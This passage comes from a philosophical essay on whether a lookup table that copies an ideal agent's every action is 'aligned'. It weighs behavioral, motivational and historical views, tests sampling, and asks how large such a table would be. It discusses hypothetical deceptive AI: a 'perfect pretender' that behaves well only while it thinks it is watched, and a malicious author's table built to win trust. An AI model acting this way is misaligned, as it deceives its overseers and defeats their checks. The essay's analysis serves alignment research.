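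Assuming that the robot is rational doesn't rule out the perfect pretender. A robot that wants to poison the family but wrongly believes that someone is always watching may still be rational. To reject this explanation, the interpreter also has to assume that the robot's beliefs are mostly true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar problem with language models. We are fairly sure what a dog wants, so we can infer what it believes about unattended food from how it acts. But we may know neither the beliefs nor the goals of a language model, and the paper allows that there may be no fact about which combination is the real one.

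The rule-follower is harder to reject because it accurately describes how the table works. The program outputs the stored action whatever the rewards are. A dispositionalist can reply that following rules which always serve the family is one way of wanting to help them. This reply is consistent, but it credits the table with a desire because of rule-following that Armstrong and Mindermann describe as ignoring every reward.

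All of these explanations predict the same behavior, but it can still matter which one is true. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, compares sets of preferences that are "prediction-identical" in this way with two theories of gravity that no data could distinguish. A physicist could use either theory, but the difference between explanations would matter to the family if they bought a more capable robot and instructed it to pursue whatever goals the old one had. If the old robot was maximizing *R*, the new one would be a better helper, but if it was minimizing −*R*, its preferences were the reverse of the family's, and the new robot would competently work against them.

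### How exact a goal has to be

Even an observer who assumes rationality may not be able to identify a single goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard discuss a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. An experimenter could test this by swapping the cheese for something else, but one can always describe a slightly more specific goal, and it is hard to say in general how to tell the two apart. The household robot might want clean dishes, finished chores or a contented family. None of its four inputs carries information about the dishes or the family's mood, so no row of its table could distinguish these goals.

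Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would help, because very different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, since the networks were very simple and the classifier was given only raw weights. The result also matters little for the aligned table, because we already know how the table works.

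They think a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well some model fits a system. They read Dennett as saying that several interpretations can be equally valid if each makes successful predictions.

A dispositionalist can accept much of this. Mountains exist even though nobody can say exactly where one ends. In the same way, a robot might want to help the family even if there is no fact about whether it wants clean dishes or finished chores. People's desires are often just as vague, so if vagueness showed that the table wants nothing, it would show the same about people. The choice between *R* and −*R* is a more serious problem, because it concerns whether the robot wants to help the family or harm it.

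Suppose the dispositionalist solves that problem by assuming that the system is rational and has mostly true beliefs. The table then has the right goals, and the four claims no longer conflict, because the claim that the table has no goals is false. But the motivational view loses most of its point. If any system that behaves rightly in every possible situation has the right goals, then requiring the right goals adds nothing to requiring the right behavior. The perfect pretender, the motivational view's most persuasive example, would also be impossible, because a system that behaves exactly like the ideal agent would have the ideal agent's goals.

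### Goals in the table's history

Another way to choose between *R* and −*R* is to look at the table's history. If the ideal agent supplied the table's actions because it wanted to help the family, perhaps the table has that goal rather than the opposite one.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky recommends asking where the improbability of such a table came from. Picking one table out of the household robot's 3^1,364 possible tables takes about as much information as 2,162 yes-or-no answers provide, and that information had to come from somewhere. If someone generates every possible table at random and then picks out one that behaves like a human being, Yudkowsky says the consciousness was in whatever did the picking. If a philosopher insists that the right table came up by chance, Yudkowsky traces the improbability to the philosopher, who specified that this would happen.

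Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to people who expect a powerful AI to turn out moral no matter how it is built. Describing how designers chose an AI from a huge number of possible designs can explain why it does improbably nice things. Without an explanation like that, there is no reason to expect them.

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant has made a related conjecture that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be something with the structure of an agent in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. A giant lookup table that behaves like an agent is not an immediate counterexample, because using an agent may be the only way to find one. Garrabrant suggests that an agent's structure might consist of a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

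Whether the conjecture is true depends on what "behaving like an agent" means. If it means behaving in a way that only such a structure can produce, the conjecture is trivially true. If it means something like acting in ways that reliably bring about some outcome, bacteria qualify. Bacteria contain no obvious search, and natural selection, which produced them, has no model of the world. The conjecture would then seem to be false, unless natural selection counts as an agent. Chess endgame tables fit the conjecture better, since the program that computes them searches for moves that lead to checkmate.

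Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't show that the aligned table has goals, because the agent could be outside the table. Shah makes a similar point in the comments on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, where a reader cited Yudkowsky's essay and suggested that goal-directed behavior must have gone into creating, or at least specifying, the lookup-table tic-tac-toe player. Shah agreed that some goal or desire picks out the behavior we want from all possible behaviors, but said this goal "need not be internal to the AI system".

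In Block's example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. His play looks brilliant, but he learned the method from a comic book, and it is no evidence of his intelligence. The same goes for goals, because Jones's moves on both boards are directed at checkmate, but the aim belongs to the grandmasters. Jones can't even win both games, because if he wins on one board he loses on the other.

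A system can have its own goals even if somebody else made it. Block says that if programmers gave a machine mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as children's intelligence is their own even though they owe it to their parents. But when his lookup machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of. Similarly, an AI that acquires a goal in training and uses it to choose actions has that goal itself. The builder of the aligned table gave it the ideal agent's finished decisions without the goals that produced them.

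### Three identical tables

Suppose that three household robots contain exactly the same 1,364 rows. The first robot's rows came from the ideal agent, which wanted to help the family. A malicious author wrote the second robot's rows, hoping that the family would come to trust the robot and buy a later model that would rob them. The third robot's rows are the result of chance. If alignment depends on the goals in a table's history, these robots differ in alignment:

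| View | Rows from the ideal agent | Rows from the malicious author | Rows from chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioral view | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Motivational view, with goals as internal states | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Motivational view, with goals as patterns of behavior | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Motivational view, with goals in the table's history | Aligned | Misaligned | Neither |

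Two identical objects can plausibly differ because of their histories. A forged banknote is still counterfeit even if nobody can tell it from a real one. Philosophers of biology often say that the heart's function is to beat because hearts spread through natural selection by beating. So a defender of the historical view can say that the second robot's good behavior is part of a plan to rob the family.

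The family has a reason to find out who wrote the rows. If the malicious author did, they shouldn't buy the later model. And if they didn't already know that every row was right, they should suspect that this author had hidden a few harmful ones. These reasons make the author's goals evidence about other robots or unchecked rows, but they don't show that this robot is any worse than the other two.

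An engineer could, at least in principle, tell the ideal agent from a perfect pretender by examining how each one works. But if these three robots got mixed up in a warehouse, no examination would show which was which, because they are the same inside as well as outside. If their alignment still differed, someone could know everything about how a robot works and everything it would ever do without knowing whether it was aligned.

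Selection is also a problem for the historical view. Suppose the ideal agent finds the robot with the chance rows, checks all 1,364 of them and recommends it to the family. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the ideal agent is responsible for the family having this table. If that gives the table the right goals, the robot has become aligned without any change inside it. If it doesn't, defenders of the historical view have to explain why writing a row gives a table a goal and choosing the same row does not.

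Mistakes cause a different problem. If the ideal agent's builder accidentally recorded "help" after every harmful request, the robot would assist with crimes, although everyone who made it had good intentions. It would be odd to say that the robot itself wanted to help the family. Tugby describes a similar example, a weapon that pursues innocent people against its designer's intentions. Philosophers who define goals by plasticity and persistence conclude that a designer's intentions don't determine a system's goals. They treat goal-directedness as a fact about how a system works now, so a system that came about by accident could have it too.

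Block holds that the conversation machine is unintelligent because its processing is simple, whether its replies echo somebody's thoughts or came about by accident. Applied to goals, his view implies that none of the three robots has any, because each only finds the right row.

We can still call the first table benevolent in the way that we call a letter sincere. A letter is sincere if its writer meant it, and the same words could come from a con artist or a random text generator. The sincerity is a fact about the writer rather than the paper, just as the wish to help the family is a fact about the ideal agent rather than the table.

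The historical view doesn't remove the conflict between the four claims, because it gives the right goals only to the table that came from the ideal agent. The table that came from chance matches the ideal agent just as well but has no goals in its history. It is therefore aligned under the principle that whatever matches the ideal agent is aligned, but not under the principle that alignment requires the right goals. Someone who wants to keep both principles by giving the table goals has to say that goals are patterns of behavior and that even a table nobody wrote wants to help the family.

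## The view that "aligned" names several properties

People might use "aligned" for several properties, and the table might have some of them and lack others. "Is the table aligned?" would then have no single answer, much as "Which city is bigger?" may have none until someone says whether they mean area or population. Defenders of the earlier views have all treated alignment as one property and argued about whether the table has it.

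### What has to be aligned

Researchers use the word "aligned" in different ways. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found diverse interpretations of the term, and some of the papers didn't define it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that not all the definitions in the literature are compatible.

Jha and colleagues, who sort definitions by what has to be aligned, name their three ideals task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance. They also describe "preference alignment", which researchers worried about an AI takeover use as a stand-in when they study today's systems. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many high-stakes decisions call for "cognitive alignment" as well. The aligned table meets only some of these standards:

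| Kind of alignment | Standard | Does the aligned table meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reliability | The system does what we want it to do | Yes |
| Social judiciousness | Its use doesn't create or worsen undesirable social trends | It depends on how people use it |
| Takeover avoidance | It doesn't optimize for undesirable effects in the world | Yes |
| Preference alignment | It has preference-like states, and these are desirable | No |
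| Cognitive alignment | It reasons much as its users do and reports that reasoning faithfully | No |

Social judiciousness depends on facts outside the machine. If household robots became so cheap that every family bought one, cleaners might lose their jobs even though each robot only did its chores. Robots containing the ideal agent would have the same effect, so the agent and the table always rate the same by this standard.

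An AI can avoid takeover without having good preferences, but preference alignment requires them. The lookup table can therefore fail at preference alignment without posing any risk of takeover, which is the danger that worries researchers who use preference alignment as a stand-in for takeover avoidance.

Cognitive alignment concerns an AI's reasoning rather than its goals or behavior. Keswani and colleagues report that many users they surveyed called it "essential" when an AI's rationale mattered to them. If the household robot could talk and someone asked why it had left the dishes, it would repeat the ideal agent's explanation, that the stop order might have been a warning. Although true of the agent, this explanation would misdescribe how the table decided.

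Jha and colleagues also argue that their three ideals compete. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements may reduce the misinformation it spreads, but it also makes the model more capable, which worries people who fear a takeover. So progress toward one ideal can set back another, though it doesn't follow that no system could meet all three. The view that "aligned" names several properties requires only that the properties differ, which the table is enough to establish.

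Großmann goes further and argues that alignment is not well defined. One reason is that a system might have to match people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these can conflict. If a parent on a strict diet tells the robot to bake a cake, an agent that follows instructions will bake it, and one that serves the parent's interests might not. But for each of these targets there will be an ideal agent and a table copied from it, and we can still ask whether the table's lack of goals matters. Disagreement about the target therefore doesn't explain why people disagree about the table. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) comes closer to explaining it, because it treats value alignment as a class of problems that arise among agents with differing goals and information. The table hardly fits that description,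 since it has no goals to differ from anyone's.

Großmann also warns against judging alignment by outcomes. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, exactly as its developers wanted. If transformers later did great damage, a definition based on outcomes would make that AI misaligned in retrospect. Großmann recommends setting the target beforehand, just as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. By that standard, waiting after a stop order is right even if it turns out there was no danger.

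### Carlsmith's definition

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith says that solving the problem means achieving four things:

- avoiding a scenario in which AI systems take power that nobody meant them to have and leave humans sidelined or dead
- gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost every mental task
- building superintelligent AI agents
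- becoming able to get those agents' best work from them safely

Carlsmith deliberately leaves open what part the agents' motivations play in this. He contrasts his definition with "complete alignment", in which AI systems fully share the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection. He doubts that complete alignment is necessary to get the main benefits.

Carlsmith's terms let us describe what a table would achieve without deciding whether it is aligned. Imagine a vast table that does superhuman medical research. It makes no plans, so it isn't an agent, roughly as he uses the word. If people had the table without ever building a superintelligent agent, they would have "avoided" the alignment problem, in his terms, while still gaining some of the benefits. But if they had filled in the rows by running a superintelligent ideal agent, they would already have built the kind of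 system the problem is about.

Motivations still matter in Carlsmith's account as a means. He wants superintelligent help with designing the next generation of AI, so at least some AI agents must choose to give that help when they have other options. This claim is about how agents could be safe and useful, and it doesn't make good motives part of the definition.

### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to test whether people disagree about anything besides the meaning of a word. He starts with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if going round means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man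 and the squirrel went.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal, to a first approximation, if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. To test whether their dispute is verbal, they should stop using the word and see whether any part of the original dispute remains. If two people argue about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find that without the word "planet" they agree about everything else, including its size and orbit. But if they argue about whether a defendant is a murderer, they will probably still disagree about who killed the victim after they stop using the word "murderer".

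The test has an exception. Chalmers thinks a few words, such as "ought" and "conscious", may express ideas so basic that nothing simpler could replace them. People who ban such a word may be unable to state a real disagreement.

In arguments about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered ones. Here, "aligned₁" could mean that a system would act rightly after every input history, and "aligned₂" that the right internal goals produce its behavior. People who hold the behavioral and motivational views can then agree that the ideal agent is both, the table and the perfect pretender are only aligned₁, and the harmful table is neither. Those who say the table has goals may also need to avoid the word "goal". They and their opponents can agree that the table behaves as if it wanted to help the family and that no state inside it represents the family's welfare.

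But new labels could hide a disagreement, so we should go through the questions people may mean when they ask whether the table is aligned.

The table would do exactly as much harm as the ideal agent. That may be some harm, because even an ideal agent can cause an accident it could not have foreseen. Neither side has reason to dispute this.

**Does the table care about anyone?** Both sides say no if caring requires an internal goal, and both can say yes if it requires only a pattern of helpful behavior. A real disagreement would remain if someone thought the table felt concern for the family, because "conscious" may be one of Chalmers's basic words. But the behavioral view doesn't imply that the table feels anything, and its defenders can deny that it does.

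**Does it deserve credit?** Both sides can give the credit to the ideal agent. This doesn't weaken the behavioral view, because its defenders don't regard alignment as an achievement.

**Can someone predict its behavior from a sample?** Suppose inspectors don't know what is inside a household robot, and they check its responses to 100 of the 1,364 possible histories, picked at random. If the robot contains the agent that cares too much about finishing chores, 43 of the 1,364 responses are wrong, and the inspectors have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If it contains a table with a single wrong row, their chance of finding it is about 7 percent. A sample with no errors can therefore be better evidence about a system whose responses all come from the same goals, unless those goals cause trouble only in rare situations. Both sides can accept this, along with Großmann's point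 that finite observations cannot in general certify that a system with an unlimited range of inputs is aligned.

If the behavioral and motivational views differ only about whether to call the table "aligned", the dispute between them is verbal. But people who agree about the table may still disagree about what they want from AI.

### What research and regulation should aim at

Chalmers recommends replacing "What is X?" with questions about what job we want X to do and what could do it. In law, the job is often to protect people. Suppose a government bans misaligned household robots. If "misaligned" means having bad internal goals, the robot that helps with every crime remains legal, because its table has no goals. If the law requires every robot to have good goals, it bans the aligned table, which is as safe as the ideal agent. A definition based on conduct works better for this purpose.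 But inspectors can't test every situation, so the law might still require companies to provide evidence about what goes on inside their systems.

Chalmers acknowledges that words matter in law, where the meaning of "murder" or "marriage" can change someone's life. The meaning of "alignment" could matter in the European Union's AI Act. Jha and colleagues point out that the Act mentions "alignment with human intent" but doesn't distinguish their three ideals when it discusses audits. An auditor might therefore check a model for demographic bias when the main worry was whether it could copy itself without permission, or the reverse. "Aligned" also sounds like praise, so a customer who hears that a robot is aligned may assume that it cares about people and trust it with tasks that nobody has tested it on.

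A laboratory with money for one research project could test its models in more situations or try to find out what goals they have. Two researchers might agree about everything in the thought experiment and still choose differently, because one thinks hidden bad goals are likely in real systems and the other doesn't. Jha and colleagues are right that such disagreements are often about facts. They argue that since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who put other ideals first must think it implausible. But a researcher could also expect a takeover and doubt that their own work would help prevent it.

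Systems that are each aligned can still cause harm together, so Großmann wants developers and institutions to put more effort into continually monitoring how AI affects society and into keeping someone accountable for what it does. Checking a robot's rows or goals would be only part of that work.

People may also disagree about values, for instance about whether anything besides an AI companion's behavior should matter. They can state this disagreement without the word "aligned". If they also avoid "should" and its synonyms, they may be unable to state it, but by Chalmers's exception that doesn't make the disagreement verbal.

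### Whether alignment is a natural kind

Someone who holds the motivational view may object that the numbered words miss the point, because "aligned" already has a meaning and applying it to the table is a mistake.

Block imagines a critic of his verdict on the conversation machine, who says that people normally judge intelligence by what a system can do, so by adding a condition about its insides, Block is only giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Block replies that the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances. When we learn that Jones has been copying his chess moves from grandmasters, we stop counting his play as evidence of intelligence, and we don't need to redefine the word to do so.

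Block also appeals to Hilary Putnam's account of words for natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature whether or not we name them. "Gold" refers to whatever belongs to the same scientific kind as most of the things people have called gold. Iron pyrite may pass every everyday test for gold and still not be gold. A chemist who points this out has discovered something about pyrite without changing the meaning of "gold". Similarly, the table may pass the usual tests for alignment without being aligned.

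Chalmers gives reason to doubt that such discoveries settle much. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the biologist Linnaeus could agree on every fact about whales and disagree only about whether "fish" should be defined by outward appearance or by biological kind. Even if Putnam's account shows that Ishmael misuses the word, it doesn't show that he is wrong about whales.

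The appeal to Putnam also requires agreed examples, and alignment has no obvious set of them. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" dates only from around 2016. If the examples are loyal human assistants, like the one in Christiano's definition, what they have in common probably includes having goals, so the table doesn't belong with them. If the examples are the language models that companies now describe as aligned, nobody knows what they have in common internally, and it might not include anything much like goals.

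Block considers the similar possibility that human beings turn out to work like his machine. On some theories of reference, he says, he would then have to admit that the machine is intelligent. He can accept this because he is confident that people don't work that way. Nobody can be as confident about what produces the good behavior of today's AI systems.

Another of Block's critics suggests that a system built very differently from us might lack intelligence but have "shmintelligence", and asks why intelligence should be any better. Block answers that his machine lacks the rich processing that intelligence requires, so it isn't merely different. Someone could likewise call the table "shmaligned" and ask why being aligned is any better. A defender of the motivational view would then have to say what people lose by having the table instead of an aligned system, and the answer would depend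 on what they wanted it for.

In this respect "aligned" is more like "fireproof" than "gold". Builders need doors that resist fire, and any door that does is fireproof, whatever it is made of. Christiano's definition also serves a purpose. It picks out one research problem, and it makes sense to define that problem by what a system is trying to do. Systems with the right goals might still form a natural kind, if having those goals reliably explained good behavior in many different machines. That would be a good reason to have a term for them, and "intent alignment" already exists.

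## Whether a table could match an ideal agent in every situation

All of these views accept that the table does what the ideal agent would do in every possible situation. Someone who rejects this claim can keep the three claims that conflict with it. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a situation. If the table has to deal with the real world, its enormous size may also matter.

### Two tic-tac-toe players

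In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe players, one that calculates its moves and one that looks them up. They seem to match perfectly until Shah reverses the rule for winning, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The player that calculates its moves adapts, but the one that looks them up will lose to "any opponent with half a brain".

The first player uses minimax. It works through every way the game could continue and scores each finished game 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Then it works backward. A position where it is the player's own turn is worth as much as the best move available, and a position where it is the opponent's turn is worth as much as the move that is worst for the player. Suppose the player has noughts and must move here:

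```
O  O  .
O  X  X
X  .  X
```

Taking the top right square completes a row of noughts. If the player takes the bottom middle instead, the opponent has to take the top right, which completes two lines of crosses.

| Move | Score if three in a row wins | Score if three in a row loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top right | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom middle | −1 | 1 |

Minimax chooses the top right under the ordinary rule and the bottom middle under the reversed rule. The table stores "top right" for this position, so it makes that move under both rules and loses under the reversed one.

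However, Shah's minimax player takes both the board and the rules as input, while the table takes only the board, so it is not surprising that they play differently when the rules change. A programmer could remove this difference by changing either player. If the ordinary rule is a fixed part of the minimax program, that player will also go on making three in a row after the reversal, even though it still calculates every move. If the table's input includes the rule, it can store two moves for each position. Shah remarks in the comments that the original table is "not that giant". Tic-tac-toe has 4,520 positions in which the game is not yet over, so a table with 9,040 rows would play both versions perfectly.

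A minimax player that reads the rules can also play under a rule nobody thought of in advance, while a table works only for the rules it lists. But if each rule has to fit within a fixed number of characters, there are finitely many possible rules, and a large enough table covers them all.

The aligned table has a row for every input history, so it covers any change that somebody announces. Suppose the robot understood speech, and the family told it that "stop" would mean "pause" from now on. The rows for histories containing this announcement would store what the ideal agent does after hearing it. If the family changed their minds without telling the robot, the ideal agent wouldn't know, so the table would still match it. Shah's example therefore shows that a table can match an agent on one set of inputs and not on a larger set, but it doesn't show that the aligned table would fail to match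 the ideal agent.

The table may need more rows than it first appears, because inputs can differ in timing as well as text. McDermott points out that an interrogator could type "Mary had a little lamb" once slowly and once quickly, then ask which was which. To answer, a table would need separate rows for different typing speeds. Timing matters for outputs too. Block's Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a table imitating her has to store a delay with each reply. Including timing makes the table much bigger, but still finite as long as the system measures time in steps of some fixed size.

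### What counts as a situation

Other changes don't arrive as inputs. A part can break, an engineer can edit or retrain the system, or the system can keep running past the last row of its table.

*Behavior versus structure* points out that two programs that sort every list correctly behave alike, even if one uses quicksort and the other bubble sort. Quicksort picks an item, divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and then sorts each group the same way. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. The two programs can produce different results if a fault makes one comparison come out wrong. Quicksort may put an item in the wrong group for good, while bubble sort may correct the mistake on its next pass.

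The same is true of the ideal agent and the table, so whether they can match depends on what "every possible situation" means. If it means every input history, with the machinery intact, the table can match the agent, but this leaves out damage, editing, retraining and anything past the horizon, all of which matter to people who use AI systems. If it also includes changes to the machinery, a system's internal structure affects the behavior that has to match, and two systems this different are unlikely to agree everywhere.

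On the wider reading, it is unclear what would count as a match. A fault could erase the ideal agent's memory of unfinished chores, but the table has no such memory, so no fault in the table corresponds to this one. The table also shouldn't copy the agent in every damaged state, since an agent that has lost its concern for the family is no longer ideal. If the table instead had to act rightly after every alteration, nothing would count as aligned, because any physical system, including the ideal agent, could be altered so that it acts wrongly.

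A builder could try to make a new table that treats alterations as inputs. A sensor would report which part had broken, and new rows would list the right action for each combination of history and report. But someone could alter the new table too, and no table can have a separate row for each of its own possible faults. If each row could hold any of three actions, a table with *N* rows can have the wrong action in a single row in 2*N* ways. The household robot's table has 1,364 rows, so it has 2,728 such faults. Adding rows doesn't help, because each new row adds two more possible faults.

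A defender of the behavioral view can reply that a table doesn't need a row for every fault. The builder could store each action three times and have the program take the majority. The robot would then take the right action after a fault in any one copy, and it still wouldn't have a goal.

Retraining is harder for a table to imitate. If someone explains to the ideal agent that it should also do chores for visitors, the explanation is an input, and the table's rows for later histories already reflect it. But if an engineer makes the same change by editing the agent's goals, someone would have to rewrite every affected row for the table to still match the agent.

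Someone who holds the motivational view might welcome the wider reading, because it makes a system's internal structure relevant to its behavior. But structure then matters only as evidence of what the system would do after a fault or an edit. The wider reading also means that neither side can use the table as an example. If the table no longer behaves perfectly, a defender of the behavioral view can agree that it isn't aligned and attribute this to its behavior, but can no longer cite it as something aligned without goals. The table can therefore test their disagreement only on the narrower reading. I see no reason not to adopt that reading, provided both sides remember that a table that is right in "every situation" may still break.

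### Running past the last row

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood says that a finite table given an input it doesn't cover might return nothing, print an error message or blow up, but it won't return the right answer. Limiting the comparison to the robot's working life avoids this problem, but one might object that the limit is artificial.

As Block replied about his conversation machine, people can't go on forever either. Even if medicine removed every natural limit on life, accidents would still kill people, and programmers could make a table that lasts as long as the median person.

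The critic may reply that each person could then go on indefinitely, barring accidents, while each table must end at some definite point. Block suggests two ways around this. One is that if people can remember only two hundred years of conversation, a table could loop back to its beginning after a thousand years, and only a being with a longer memory would notice the repetition. Such a table might match a person, but it would not match an ideal agent that never forgets.

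Alternatively, the programmers could keep adding to the table while it runs. The household robot's builder could stay five steps ahead. After the first input, only 340 of the 1,364 rows could still apply, so the builder could discard the rest and add 1,024 new ones to cover one more step. The robot would never run out of rows or need more than 1,364 at a time. But to write the new rows, the builder has to keep running the ideal agent on what has actually happened in the house. McDermott imagines actors who similarly stay a few exchanges ahead of an interrogator, and he argues that the interrogator is really talking to the actors after a delay. By the same reasoning, the family would really be dealing with the ideal agent, which does have goals.

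Block's programmers avoid this result because they never see the interrogator's inputs. But then they can't tell which branches to discard, so they must extend them all, and the table grows without limit.

### A table with different rows

Hanoch Ben-Yami's objection to Block also depends on which changes count. In his interview with Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, Ben-Yami says we know Block's machine is unintelligent without knowing anything about its mechanism. The machine can reproduce only answers that somebody gave it in advance, and if they had given it unintelligent answers, it would answer unintelligently. Ben-Yami counts this as a fact about the machine's linguistic abilities that the interrogator happens not to know. The abstract of *Behaviorism and psychologism* ends with Wittgenstein's thought that, as far as psychology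 is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

Someone could use a similar argument to deny, without mentioning goals, that the table is aligned. The table would harm people if its builder had stored harmful actions, so it lacks an ability to act well that doesn't depend on what is stored in it.

But storing different rows changes the machine into a different one, rather than giving the finished machine an input. If changes of that kind count, the ideal agent has the same weakness, since it would have acted cruelly if its makers had given it cruel goals. Ben-Yami could answer that a person who learns false facts still reasons sensibly from them, while the machine repeats whatever it receives. However, Block's machine also replies sensibly if an interrogator tells it something false during the conversation. The person does better only if writing the rows counts as telling the machine something,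 as a teacher tells a pupil something. To decide whether it does, we would have to look at what the rows do inside the machine, which Ben-Yami's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The size of the table

The household robot's table would fit on any computer, but a table for ordinary conversation would be too large to store. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate of about 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour's test takes about a hundred sentences. This gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe.

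McDermott's estimate of 10^17,500 entries is larger partly because he allows messages of up to 500 characters, whether or not they make sense. The 10^367 messages possible at a single turn would not fit in the observable universe even at one per cubic Planck length (an extremely small unit of volume), because its volume is only about 2 × 10^185 of those units.

Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, and a table would need a row for each one to cover just a page or two of text. Images raise the same problem. If a robot saw only a 100 by 100 grid of black and white dots, it could see any of 2^10,000 pictures, or about 10^3010, at a single moment.

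Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass under the laws of physics. He assumes that speech carries about 5 bits of information per word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second. There are then about 2^(16.7*t*) different conversations lasting *t* seconds, and the machine has to store at least one bit for each. If it can store *S* bits, the longest test it can pass lasts

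*t* = log₂ *S* / 16.7 seconds.

A lookup table the size of the universe, with one bit in every cubic Planck length, would hold about 5 × 10^183 bits and could pass a Turing Test of about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times as old, and therefore larger, the table would gain only 0.6 seconds, because each further second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Signals also take time to cross the table, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. For a table one mile in radius, with a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimeter, the limit is under six seconds. In a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber remarks that a test of a few seconds is no Turing Test at all.

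### Whether size matters

Block's machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting an analysis of a concept. But he also considers the objection that the definition is closer to a scientific principle, which should be judged by how well it works within psychology as a whole. He replies that nobody has given a reason to expect it to work well there.

He adds that any laws the machine breaks are laws of physics, not of psychology. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, people might still think just as they do now. In a world where matter was infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit inside something the size of a human head. People there could have the same psychology as we do, and the machine would still be unintelligent. So the definition can't be a law of human psychology either.

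The first of these replies also applies to the aligned table. The claim that a system is aligned if it would act rightly in every possible situation is likewise about what a concept includes, in this case alignment, and it already refers to situations that will never arise. Someone who makes that claim can hardly object that the table will never exist.

Block also thinks a version of his machine might be physically possible. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, and the tree version of the machine takes up less space. Real people also misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so programmers could match them by combining a few trees with tricks like ELIZA's. These tricks would only delay the explosion in size, but perhaps for long enough.

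McDermott doubts that a compressed lookup table would still be a lookup table. Suppose the interrogator says that his name is Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it. An exhaustive table needs a separate branch for every name he could have given. The obvious shortcut is to save the name in a labeled storage location and insert it into later replies. McDermott argues that any realistic attempt to compress the table enough would require solving hard problems about how to represent knowledge and follow a conversation, so it would amount to serious AI research.

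The aligned table has to match an ideal agent, so it can't take advantage of human lapses. McDermott's point about shortcuts also applies more strongly to it. The marker that would shrink the household robot's table to eight rows already looks something like an internal goal, so the shortcuts that would make a table small enough to build may also give it the goals it is supposed to lack.

### Avoiding the explosion

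Daniel Dennett tried to exclude Block's machine by amending the behaviorist definition to require that an intelligent system avoid an exponential explosion. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon similarly described avoiding this explosion as the task of intelligence.

Block objects that the amendment concedes psychologism and is ambiguous. He also calls it ad hoc, because the next counterexample may require another amendment. To show this, he imagines a computer that simulates you by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. Simulating a second hour requires only solving the same equations again, so the resources needed don't grow exponentially. The computer would act as you do when you do philosophy, but Block thinks it would be calculating the paths of particles, not doing philosophy. He acknowledges that he hasn't fully argued for this.

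A simulation of the ideal agent would match it after every input history without a table or a horizon. But it would be a poor example of good behavior without goals, because some state in the simulation would correspond to the agent's wish to help the family and would help cause the robot's actions. One could still argue, as with the copy of Satan, that the goal belongs to the simulated agent and not to the robot. Still, it is hard to imagine a perfect match that is smaller than the table and clearly has no goals.

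Scott Aaronson discusses the same explosion in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). People judge each other to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, for which he suggests a generous upper limit of 10^20 bits. A table of all conversations up to that length is finite, so a computer could in principle produce the right replies. Anyone who says that no computer could pass the Turing Test therefore has to argue about resources. They might speculate, for instance, that every program that passes needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, so that a giant table is essentially the best option. In 2011, Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this and little hope of proving it.

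If an ideal agent small enough to fit in a robot existed, it would refute the corresponding speculation about alignment, because it would be a compact system that acts rightly. The thought experiment requires only that such an agent be conceivable, not that anyone could build it.

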